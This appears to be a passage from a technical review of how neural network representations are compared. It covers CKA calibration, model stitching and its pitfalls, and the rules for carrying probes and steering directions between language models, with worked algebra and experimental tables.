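Roeder and colleagues' theorem can't explain this agreement, because a vision model and a language model have different inputs and outputs. If the agreement is real, it must come from something the two kinds of data share. That might be the world itself, or the selection of things that people photograph and write about.

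Gröger and colleagues applied the shuffling test from the first section to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images paired with text. They set a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise, it is zero. For example, if CKA is 0.50 and τ is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.17. When they reported the best match over all layers, they also searched for the best match in the shuffled data.

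They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but left it near 0.85 for the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Chance affects this overlap much less than it affects CKA, because with 1,024 items unrelated models share only about 1% of neighbours, however many dimensions their representations have.

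Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the claim about distances. Agreement fell to about 5% when shared relations had to match in cosine similarity to within 0.01.

This weakens the claim that models share one geometry, but a linear map could still relate them, since it can stretch space unevenly and change every distance. This would be hard to test with these data because the longest representations had eight times as many numbers as there were items, so a linear map would probably have fitted even the shuffled pairs exactly.

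### Two explanations for shared neighbours

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agreement comes from hidden variables that the researchers built into the data. They invented pairs of languages with a layered grammar. One symbol expands into two, each of these expands into two more, and after four rounds the result is a sentence of 16 tokens. The languages in each pair share the upper rules but have different lower rules and vocabularies. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same abstract structure but no words in common.

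The best possible next-token predictor for such a language works out the hidden symbols from the words upwards, then works back down to the next word. If successive layers carry out these steps, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers. They should never be identical, because the model still needs the details of the language it is predicting. Doshi and colleagues saw this pattern in small transformers. They also saw it between two transformers trained separately, one on each language, and it was stronger when the languages shared more rules.

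The trained models therefore agreed because of variables behind their data, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests. But the experiment shows only that a shared hierarchy is enough to produce the agreement, not that models of real languages and images agree for the same reason.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish *similarity*, where translations have the same neighbours, from *alignment*, where one model stores the shared information along the same directions for both languages. Alignment required enough training sentences that mixed the languages. Without alignment, a probe trained on one language may fail on the other even when translations have the same neighbours.

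*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) traces the agreement between models to objects' attributes. It treats the representation of an object as a weighted sum of attribute directions plus noise. The object's attributes are the same for every model, but the directions, weights and noise differ.

Suppose a dog is an animal and tame, a wolf is an animal and wild, and a jeep is a vehicle and metal. All the attribute directions are at right angles to each other. The first model gives "animal" and "vehicle" a weight of 0.6 and the other attributes 0.8, and the second model swaps the weights. The cosine similarity of dog and wolf is then 0.36 in the first model and 0.64 in the second, while dog and jeep score 0 in both. The wolf is therefore the dog's nearest neighbour in both models, but at different distances. Bangachev and colleagues prove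 more generally that an object's close neighbours are those that share enough attributes with it, provided that the noise is small and the attribute directions are nearly at right angles.

In this example, a linear map relates the two models exactly because it only has to rescale each attribute. If the weight of "animal" varied differently across objects in the two models, no single matrix would relate them exactly.

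Their experiments support parts of this account. Sparse features often agreed across models better than the full representations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, with disagreement falling roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency. Errors in statistical estimates shrink at the same rate as data increases, so the models seem to be estimating something in common. But what they estimate could be a property of the texts people write, including the mistakes in them.

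### What agreement leaves open about meaning and cause

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that agreement between models cannot determine what a representation is about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a model sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or "a dog or a badly lit horse". Both interpretations remain possible even if a second model has the same state. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how later parts of the model use the state and whether that use helps the model succeed at a task.

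Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about causes, sorting claims by the three levels of evidence in Judea Pearl's theory of causality. If activations at some layer predict when a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say the intervention works on the tested prompts. Neither result shows what would have happened on a particular prompt under a change nobody made.

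By this standard, a linear map between two models is only evidence of association. A researcher has to change a direction in both models to show that it controls refusal in both. Such an experiment shows what the models use, but it doesn't necessarily identify the variable behind the data. In the dot example, changing the stored value of u₁³ could reliably move the dot in a model's output, even though the model never stored position.

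Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which alternatives their evidence can't rule out. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no analysis of those texts can separate them. Methods that learn from pairs of texts can separate concepts, up to order and scale, if the pairs vary in enough different ways.

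## How stitching can succeed without shared information

Stitching tests a linear map by feeding one network's mapped activations into a second network and checking whether the second can still perform its task. A stitched network can reach full accuracy even when its two halves learned to respond to different things, such as colour and shape. Success therefore doesn't show that the halves share information, although it looks like stronger evidence than a close match between activations because it concerns what the networks do.

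### Joining two networks

The researcher cuts two trained networks at some layer and joins the early layers of one, the *sender*, to the later layers of the other, the *receiver*, with a small map called the *stitch*. The researcher then freezes both halves, trains the stitch, and compares the combined network's accuracy with the receiver's. If the receiver scores 95% alone and 93% after stitching, the *stitching penalty* is 2 points.

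In most image networks, a layer's output is a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one number for each *channel*. The stitch is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix to the list at every position. In a transformer, the stitch applies the same matrix to every token.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) to test whether different image representations capture the same information. Their stitched networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. Early layers sometimes worked even when they came from a network trained on a different task, which suggests that those layers compute features useful for many tasks.

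Two groups returned to the method in 2021. One of them, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, used it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to test an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The error rose by at most about 3 points when they stitched image networks trained from different random starts, and by at most about 5 points when the sender had learned its representation without labels. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different representations would fail to stitch.

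In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) asked the narrower question of whether one network can perform its task using another's representations. With two copies of a 20-layer image network, it could at nearly every layer. Accuracy was lowest when the networks were joined after the first convolution, but even there the combined network kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy.

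### Training on answers or on activations

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the stitch. In *task loss matching*, the researcher runs inputs through the combined network and adjusts the stitch so that the network's outputs better match either the correct labels or the receiver's own output probabilities. In *direct matching*, the researcher records both networks' activations on the same inputs, fits the stitch by least squares, and runs the combined network only for testing.

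Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed at several others where task loss matching succeeded. Direct matching uses least squares, which gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, but the receiver's output may depend on other directions.

They also started from the least-squares stitch and trained it further on the task. The answers improved while R² between the mapped activations and the receiver's own activations fell, so a stitch can work better by matching the receiver less closely. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to keep accuracy while lowering CKA. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas stitches between separately trained networks of the same family had an average CKA of 0.92.

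### Stitching colours into a digit recogniser

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that use different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour behind random digits. They trained a third on plain colours alone. They then trained and tested the stitches on images in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1.

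The table gives accuracy on those images, with the join before the first main block of layers.

| Network | Alone | Stitched into the digit network | Receiving from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour, with digits present | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plain colour | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Stitching the colour networks into the digit network did not reduce performance, and the same was true at every other layer tested. The digit network even improved when stitched to itself, so the stitch did more than align two representations.

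Bansal and colleagues treat an improvement as a sign that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's. By that rule, the plain-colour and digit representations are each better than the other, because the plain-colour representation raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit representation raises the plain-colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%.

One objection is that a colour network may still pass on traces of the digit's shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain colours, stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and used only plain colours to train and test the stitch. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits and 100% on the colours, at every layer. The stitch had learned to turn red into activations that the receiver classifies as a 0. (The receiver did not get better at its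 job, since ten plain colours are easier to tell apart than ten handwritten digits.)

A further experiment stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers, even though the stitch matched each digit with the wrong one.

Finally, they replaced the sender with random vectors. They drew one vector for each of the ten digits, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and trained a stitch from these copies to the digit network. This stitch also reached full accuracy.

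The same thing happened with larger networks. In the next table, *stylised* images are photographs repainted to make texture useless for identifying the object, so a network has to rely on shape. The bird-song network classifies pictures of sound recordings.

| Sender | Receiver | First join | Third join | Last join | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | ImageNet photographs | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
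| Photographs, ten classes | Bird song, ten species | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | Stylised images | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised images | ImageNet photographs | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

(Smith and colleagues' text describes the bird-song network as the sender, but their results tables have it as the receiver. The 60.2% is the stylised network's score on ordinary photographs, which is higher than its score on stylised ones.)

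The last row shows that stitching can fail. In the second row, however, the stitched network sorts photographs into ten classes by labelling them as ten species of bird song. It does this more accurately than the receiver identifies real bird song. Smith and colleagues reject the Platonic hypothesis as an explanation for such results, because random noise and photographs have no underlying reality in common.

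### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suspect the stitches worked because the sender's representations formed well-separated clusters. When they spread out the random clusters, accuracy at one layer of a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. For representations that are single vectors, a short calculation shows why clusters are enough for stitching to succeed.

Suppose the inputs belong to K classes and the sender gives every input in class k the same vector c_k, with d entries. Make these *cluster centres* the columns of a matrix C. Now pick any K vectors t₁, …, t_K in the receiver's space and make them the columns of a matrix T. If the centres are linearly independent, which requires K to be at most d, then CᵀC has an inverse and we can define

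A = T (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ.

Multiplying by C gives A C = T, so A c_k = t_k for every class. We can choose t_k to be the receiver's activation for any input it assigns to class k. The stitched network then classifies everything correctly, regardless of what made the sender separate the classes.

For example, suppose a colour network represents red as (2, 1) and green as (1, 1), and a digit network has the activation (0, 3) for one example of a 0 and (4, 0) for one example of a 1. The matrix [[−4, 8], [3, −3]] sends red to (0, 3) and green to (4, 0), so the digit network labels red as 0 and green as 1. Red is no more like a 0 than a 1, and using [[4, −4], [−3, 6]] instead reverses the labels.

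Real clusters have some width. If a shade of red has the representation (2.1, 1), the first matrix sends it to (−0.4, 3.3), which is still close to (0, 3). An input at c_k + e lands at t_k + A e, and the receiver classifies it correctly if A e is too small to move it across a decision boundary. When the centres are nearly dependent, A may need large entries, which magnify the spread. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Smith and colleagues found when they widened the clusters.

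Stitching at the last layer reveals nothing about the receiver's representation, and we can show this without clusters. The receiver's remaining step is a matrix W, so the combined network computes W S f(x), where f is the sender's representation and S is the stitch. If the rows of W are linearly independent, S can be chosen to make W S equal to any matrix of the right size. Training the stitch is then the same as training a new linear classifier on the sender. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves a version of this for squared error, in which the best stitched network has exactly the same error as the sender.

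The calculation is only an analogy for most of Smith and colleagues' experiments, because a 1×1 convolution is much less flexible than a full matrix. Before the second block of their smaller network, each representation has 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 3,136 numbers. Sending ten centres to ten chosen targets would mean satisfying 31,360 equations, but the convolution's matrix has only 4,096 weights, so in general it can't match every target exactly. Stitching can still succeed, because many different activations lead the receiver to the right answer, but we can't prove from the algebra that the convolution will produce one of them.

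The restriction may explain some of the failures. Stitches from random clusters scored under 5% at the first two joins of the ImageNet network. In an older type of network with a 32×32 grid at an early layer, they scored only 40% to 80% in the worst case examined. Smith and colleagues suggest that larger grids may make it harder to form the patterns that the receiver needs, but they note that longer training might have helped.

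The calculation requires an independent centre for each possible answer. A multiple-choice test with four options needs only four, but a language model with 150,000 tokens and 3,584 numbers per representation can't give every token an independent centre. The calculation therefore doesn't apply to free text, which is another reason to give more weight to Gorbett and Jana's free-text results than to their multiple-choice scores.

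### When there are too few examples

A similar calculation covers the case from the first section, in which a map fits random noise because there are no more texts than dimensions. Let X be a table with one row for each of n texts and one column for each of the sender's d dimensions, and let Y hold any targets at all. If the rows of X are linearly independent, then

A = Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ Y

gives X A = Y exactly. In effect, every text is its own cluster. For vectors in general position, this works whenever n is at most d.

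Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in the training set. Comparing two such layers by mean CCA would require more images than the training set contains.

The problem shrinks gradually as n grows. If the targets are pure Gaussian noise and the map includes an offset, the expected R² on the fitting data is d/(n − 1), so a map from 4,096 dimensions fitted on 8,193 texts would score about 0.5 on average. Counting examples is harder when a stitch uses the same matrix at every position. Csiszárik and colleagues treat each position of each image as a separate row, but neighbouring positions are often similar, so a thousand rows from a few images may constrain the map less than a thousand separate images would.

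A test on held-out data detects this kind of overfitting, but not a map that relies on clusters. A new red image falls in the same cluster as the old ones, so the stitch maps it to a 0 too.

### Activations the receiver never normally produces

In the cluster calculation, we aimed the stitch at activations that the receiver produces for real inputs. Task loss matching does not require this. Suppose a receiver labels an image "cat" when one of its activations is positive, and that activation is always between −2 and 2 on real images. A stitch that sends every cat to 50 still classifies every cat correctly, although the receiver never produces 50 on real images.

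In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) looked for this in ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a detector for each layer to tell normal activations from unusual ones. The detectors could distinguish the outputs of most task-trained stitches from the receiver's own activations, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to their counterparts.

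They also tested each method by using it to find, for every layer of a network, the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. They then repeated the search in a network trained from a different random start, where the correct match is the layer at the same depth. The table gives the share of correct matches.

| Method | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Other network, convolutional | Other network, transformer |
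|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-trained stitching often ranked some other layer above the layer itself. Poor initialization can't explain this, because Balogh and Jelasity started every stitch from the direct match, which is the identity when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on the task then moved the stitch away from the identity.

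No method did well on transformers, where guessing among the 12 layers would be right 8% of the time. The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job in both networks, which may be less true of transformers.

### What the original results still support

These criticisms do not make every successful stitch trivial. Bansal and colleagues had already tested whether training the stitch could be enough by itself, using an untrained network as the sender. The stitching penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the sender's training mattered in their experiments.

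The value of this check depends on the data. Smith and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify plain colours perfectly from every layer they tested in an untrained network. It identified greyscale digits with 98% accuracy near the input and 83% just before the output. An untrained sender could also be stitched into the digit network with no loss when the images were plain colours. Photographs are harder, so it is stronger evidence when a trained sender succeeds on them and an untrained one fails.

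At late layers, a stitch that works with a trained sender but not an untrained one shows only that the trained sender has learned to separate the classes, which its own accuracy already showed. At the earliest layers, even random weights may preserve most of the image, so an untrained sender may work too. The most informative layers are in between, where an untrained sender fails and a linear classifier can't yet separate the classes from the trained sender's activations. If a stitch works there, the receiver's later layers are probably doing useful computation on the sender's activations.

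Stitching also avoids a weakness of geometric scores such as CKA. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation. This would lower CKA even though the representation has lost nothing, but a stitching layer can give zero weight to the extra coordinates. A stitching penalty is also easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8 because it is the accuracy lost by swapping in the other network's layers.

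Balogh and Jelasity regard a failed task-trained stitch as evidence that two representations differ, but Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good map. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, training from random starting points sometimes got stuck, while training from the least-squares map consistently did well. This suggests that a failure when starting from the least-squares map is better evidence of a difference than a failure from a random starting point.

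### Matching activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which avoided unusual activations whenever it gave a high score. It also rules out the strangest examples, where the sender is a set of random vectors, because the receiver has to process the same inputs as the sender to provide targets.

A linear map can match two networks' representations perfectly, in both accuracy and distance, even when the networks use different cues. Suppose each digit always appears on its own background colour, such as red for 0. One network classifies the images by colour and another by the digit's shape, and both collapse each class to a single point. If the colour network's ten points are linearly independent, a linear map can send them exactly to the shape network's ten points.

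Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg confirmed this weakness on photographs in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026). They added pixels of a different colour for each class to CIFAR-10 images and trained a sender that came to rely on them. The sender performed only slightly above chance on images without these pixels. When they stitched it into a network trained on ordinary images, direct matching and task loss matching both gave high similarity at deep layers.

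### Testing what the sender ignores

Their repair, *invariance-aware stitching*, trains the stitch on synthetic images. They make each one by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for a real image. The training target is the receiver's own response to the synthetic image. They then test the stitch on real images.

For example, suppose a sender responds only to colour. Its synthetic version of a 0 on red might be a red blur. A digit network does not detect a 0 in the blur, so fitting the stitch to that network's response does not teach it to map red to "0", and the stitched network fails on real images. If the sender also responds to shape, its synthetic images should preserve the features that make a 0 recognisable, and the two networks can agree.

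In Athanasiadis and colleagues' experiments, the pixel-reading sender's agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance under this method. Networks that differed only in their random start or training method lost less agreement. The method did not fix ordinary label training, because a stitch trained on the original labels never uses the receiver's response to the synthetic images. That stitch still learned the task from the synthetic images, so the images had kept the information that the sender uses.

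The second test used a pair of networks trained without the coloured pixels. Every standard kind of stitch learned to exploit the pixels, so the stitch alone introduced the cue. The invariance-aware stitches mostly did not exploit them.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of true similarity to check the new method against, and they studied only image classifiers. A low score may also be hard to interpret. Ordinary image networks often fail to respond to changes that are obvious to people, and these changes differ between networks. Two networks could therefore respond to the same features of natural photographs but respond differently to synthetic images that would not occur in practice. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images scored higher with each other, which is consistent with this concern.

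### Swapping part of a representation in both directions

Stitching in both directions does not by itself show that two networks share information, since the colour and digit networks passed that test. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) adds the stricter requirement that the two models can exchange part of a representation while the rest stays in place.

The method learns a rotation for each model, with one overall scale. After rotation, the first few coordinates should hold the information that controls behaviour. The researcher replaces those coordinates in one model with the other model's, rotates back, and checks whether the changed model behaves as the new value implies. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each model, and the final score is the worst direction's score.

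Grant tested this on small recurrent networks that read up to 20 items and then produce the same number of response tokens. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly even when its matrix had rank 2, so that its outputs all lay in a plane, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitch replaces the receiver's whole vector, so it needs only one workable vector for each behaviour. The stitch can also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

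Swapping can reveal differences that geometric scores miss. Grant compared these recurrent networks with transformers that had learned the same task. Their hidden states scored as fairly similar on CKA, but few swaps succeeded. Earlier work had found that the transformers recount the items at each step, so they have no stored count to replace.

Grant's main tests of the method used simple tasks, and the training does not guarantee that the swapped coordinates exclude irrelevant information. A rotation with one overall scale also can't correct for scale differences that vary by direction, so two linearly related models could still score poorly.

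### A bound that works in one direction

Insulla and colleagues connect stitching to how well one representation predicts another. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error on the task, and E the error that remains after the best linear prediction of the receiver's activations from the sender's. Let κ be the most that the receiver's later layers can stretch a distance. Their bound can be written as

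error of the best stitched network ≤ (√R + κ√E)².

If R is 0.04, E is 0.01 and κ is 1, the stitched network's error is at most 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound rises to 1.44, which may be too large to be useful. A good direct match therefore guarantees a good stitch only when the later layers do not magnify small errors much.

Insulla and colleagues note that the converse fails, since a good stitch doesn't guarantee aligned representations. They describe E in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, but E is closer to the unexplained variance in a regression. E can be zero while CKA is low, for example when one representation is an unevenly stretched copy of the other.

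### Controls for a fitted map

No single check rules out every trivial fit. The table lists what each can detect, for stitches and for other linear maps.

| Control | What it detects | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out inputs | A map that memorised its examples | A map that relies on class clusters |
| Pair the two networks' inputs at random and refit | A map flexible enough to fit unrelated data | Networks that share only the class labels |
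| Shuffle the pairs within each class and refit | Agreement about the class and nothing more | Networks that track different cues that vary together within a class |
| Replace the sender with an untrained network | Information that survives random layers | A sender that learned a different cue |
| Replace the sender's activations with random clusters | A receiver that accepts any separable input | Different cues, at layers where random clusters fail |
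| Replace a mapped direction with a random one of the same length | An effect that any push of that size would cause | A direction that works for an unintended reason |
| Move a suspected cue to other classes at test time | A map that relies on that cue | Cues that nobody suspected |

Each control should have the same advantages as the real map, including the number of examples, the penalty on large weights and any search for the best pair of layers.

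## Carrying probes and steering directions between language models

Stitching replaces the receiving model's whole representation, but interpretability researchers usually want to move a single direction, such as a truthfulness probe trained on labelled data. A map between two models transforms probes and steering directions differently, so researchers must first decide which they are moving.

### One rule for steering and another for probing

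Suppose h_B = A h_A, where h_A and h_B are two models' representations of the same text and A is an invertible matrix. Adding a steering direction δ to h_A then corresponds to adding A δ to h_B, because A(h_A + δ) = h_B + A δ.

A probe with weights w gives each text the score w·h_A. To get the same score from model B, we substitute A⁻¹ h_B for h_A, which gives

w·h_A = (A⁻ᵀ w)·h_B,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The matching probe therefore has the weights A⁻ᵀ w. If the map also has an offset, it cancels out of a steering direction and adds the same constant to every probe score.

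With the matrix A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] from the toy models, the vector (1, 0) in the first model becomes (2, 0) in the second if it is a steering direction, but (0.5, −0.5) if it is a probe. Adding (1, 0) in the first model raised the probability of "Paris" from 84% to 98%, and adding (2, 0) in the second does the same. As a probe in the first model, (1, 0) gives a score of 1 to the France sentence at (1, 2) and a score of 2 to a second text at (2, −1). In the second model, these texts are at (4, 2) and (3, −1), and the probe (0.5, −0.5) gives them the same scores. Using (2, 0) as the probe instead would give scores of 8 and 6, which reverses the ranking of the two texts.

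The rules agree for every direction only if A is orthogonal, because only a rotation or reflection equals its own inverse transpose. (Uniform scaling changes the length of the result but not its direction.)

When two models have representations of different lengths, the linear map between them has no inverse. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains two maps together, one in each direction, to undo each other. To carry a steering direction from model A to model B, it applies the map from A to B. To carry a probe from A to B, it applies the transpose of the map from B to A.

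### Testing both rules on the same models

Sadeghi and Becker compared the two rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted a separate ridge map in each direction on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, using a layer a little before the middle of each model. They made twelve comparisons, covering six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment.

They also used different directions for steering and probing. For steering, they took the difference between the average representations of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. For probing, they adjusted this difference to give less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Within each model, the best adjusted probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain difference. But for truthfulness, an adjusted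 direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect when both disturbed predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

The table compares each carried direction with the target model's own. For probes, it gives the share of above-chance ranking performance that remained.

| Carried direction | With the right rule | With the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 81% to 91% | −10% to 87% |
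| Steering direction | 44% to 93% | −13% to 85% |

The right rule did better than the wrong one in all twelve comparisons for both roles, though sometimes only narrowly. The choice of rule mattered most for Gemma, whose plain difference of means steers the model but barely separates the classes. Probes carried into Gemma with the wrong rule kept at most 17% of the performance of Gemma's own probe. Steering directions carried out of Gemma with the wrong rule had at most 7% of the effect of the target model's own direction.

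Probes seemed to transfer better than steering directions, keeping a larger share in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker treat this as only a tendency, because the two shares measure different things and ranking performance can't rise much above 98%. When they measured the separation between classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65% to 79% of it and kept the larger share in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts (R² of 0.13 to 0.47) less well than held-out Wikipedia text (0.48 to 0.70), so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps and not to a difference between the models.

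An orthogonal map, for which the two rules coincide, carried probes about as well as the ridge maps in ten of the twelve comparisons. It did worse for sentiment probes going into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not use an orthogonal map for steering, but *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) did in separate experiments. There, steering directions carried by a rotation scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than the target model's own directions, and those carried by linear regression scored lower still. The rotation may have done better than regression because it has less freedom to fit noise.

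A carried direction can steer the target model without resembling the target's own direction. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, yet they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as it did. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's difference of means lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Successful steering therefore shows that the carried direction affects the concept in the target, but not that it is the direction a researcher would have found by studying the target itself.

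### Carrying a tool without labels from the target

Armstrong and colleagues asked how much a researcher can carry from one model to another without labelled data for the target model. They used eleven instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a ridge map on unlabelled text and varied the text's content.

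They computed their *correctness direction* from 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the average representation of the wrong answers from the representation of the right one, then averaged these differences over all the questions. To answer a new question, they picked the candidate whose representation lay furthest along this direction. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Their sentiment probe is the difference between the average representations of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, with the cut-off halfway between the two averages.

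Both tools read information from a model, but Armstrong and colleagues carried them between models with the rule for steering directions. That choice fits the algebra because they wanted to estimate the target model's own difference of means, which is a displacement. The probe rule would instead have reproduced the source model's scores.

They measured success on the two question sets by *recovery*, the share of the target's own improvement that the carried direction achieved:

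recovery = (carried − unaided) / (own − unaided).

For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% on ARC when it chose the most probable answer, and 93% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that scored 86% would have a recovery of 28/35, or 80%.

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
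| General questions and similar texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| General questions and unlabelled task texts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions, carrying a random direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A negative recovery means the model chose worse answers with the carried direction than without it. Random directions failed on every task, so mapping a direction is not enough to make it useful.

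The task texts were either the candidate answers to 200 questions from each dataset, without labels showing which were correct, or 256 unlabelled reviews. The general set already included 600 ARC questions but none of their candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. This probably explains why the general map did poorly on ARC. Its 16% recovery there is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%. Adding candidate answers from only 25 questions per dataset raised ARC recovery to 65%, and adding ten unlabelled reviews removed about half of the gap in sentiment accuracy.

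Steering directions for refusing requests also transferred better when the fitting texts resembled the prompts on which researchers use them.

The size of the source model mattered for ARC. When the texts used to fit the map included task texts, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%, while the two smaller sources ranged from −25% to 89% across targets. In a separate test with four base models, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools recovered 93% to 101% when carried between base and instruction-tuned models.

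Carrying a probe or steering direction to a target model is worthwhile only if it is easier than building one there. Without labels, the obvious alternative is the direction in which the target's representations of the task texts vary most. On ARC, using this direction gave worse answers than the unaided model, and for sentiment it was 22 points less accurate than the target's own probe. With labels, building a direction that matched the carried one on ARC took about 25 questions. A sentiment probe carried with ten unlabelled reviews was nine points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews. Carrying therefore saves labelling work, especially when labels are scarce.

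### How much of a direction the fitting texts cover

Armstrong and colleagues trace the differences between the maps to a property of ridge regression. Put the source's representations of the fitting texts in the rows of a table X and the target's in Y, and centre both. The ridge map is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Now suppose that the target really is a linear function of the source, so that Y = XA. (With vectors as rows, the matrix goes on the right.) Then W = SA, where

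S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX.

Each eigenvalue of XᵀX measures how much the fitting texts vary along its eigenvector. S multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by s / (s + λ), so it leaves a direction almost unchanged if the texts vary a lot along it, and maps it to zero if they don't vary along it at all.

The carried version of a direction δ is δSA. The *coverage score* c is the share of δ's length that remains after S shrinks it, ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖. For example, suppose there are two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 9λ and 0, and δ has a component of 1 along each. S keeps 0.9 of the first component and none of the second, so δS is (0.9, 0) and the coverage is 0.9 / √2, or about 0.64.

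Armstrong and colleagues' Proposition 1 turns this score into a bound on the error. It assumes that, on the fitting texts and on the texts that define the tool, the target's representations satisfy y = xA + b + noise. The noise has to average zero and be independent of x. Then the expected carried direction minus the expected direction in the target is

−λ δ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ A,

and the angle θ between the two satisfies

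sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ ‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, so κ is at least 1. It is large when A stretches some other direction much more than it stretches δ.

The bound follows from how S shrinks δ. Along each eigenvector, S keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of δ's component and loses λ / (s + λ). The squares of these two fractions add up to at most 1, so the lost part of δ is no longer than ‖δ‖ √(1 − c²). Multiplying by ‖A‖ gives the largest error that this loss can cause in the target, and dividing by the length of the target's own direction, ‖δA‖, gives the bound on sin θ. If A is a rotation in the example above, κ is 1 and the bound allows an angle of about 50 degrees, compared with a true angle of 45 degrees.

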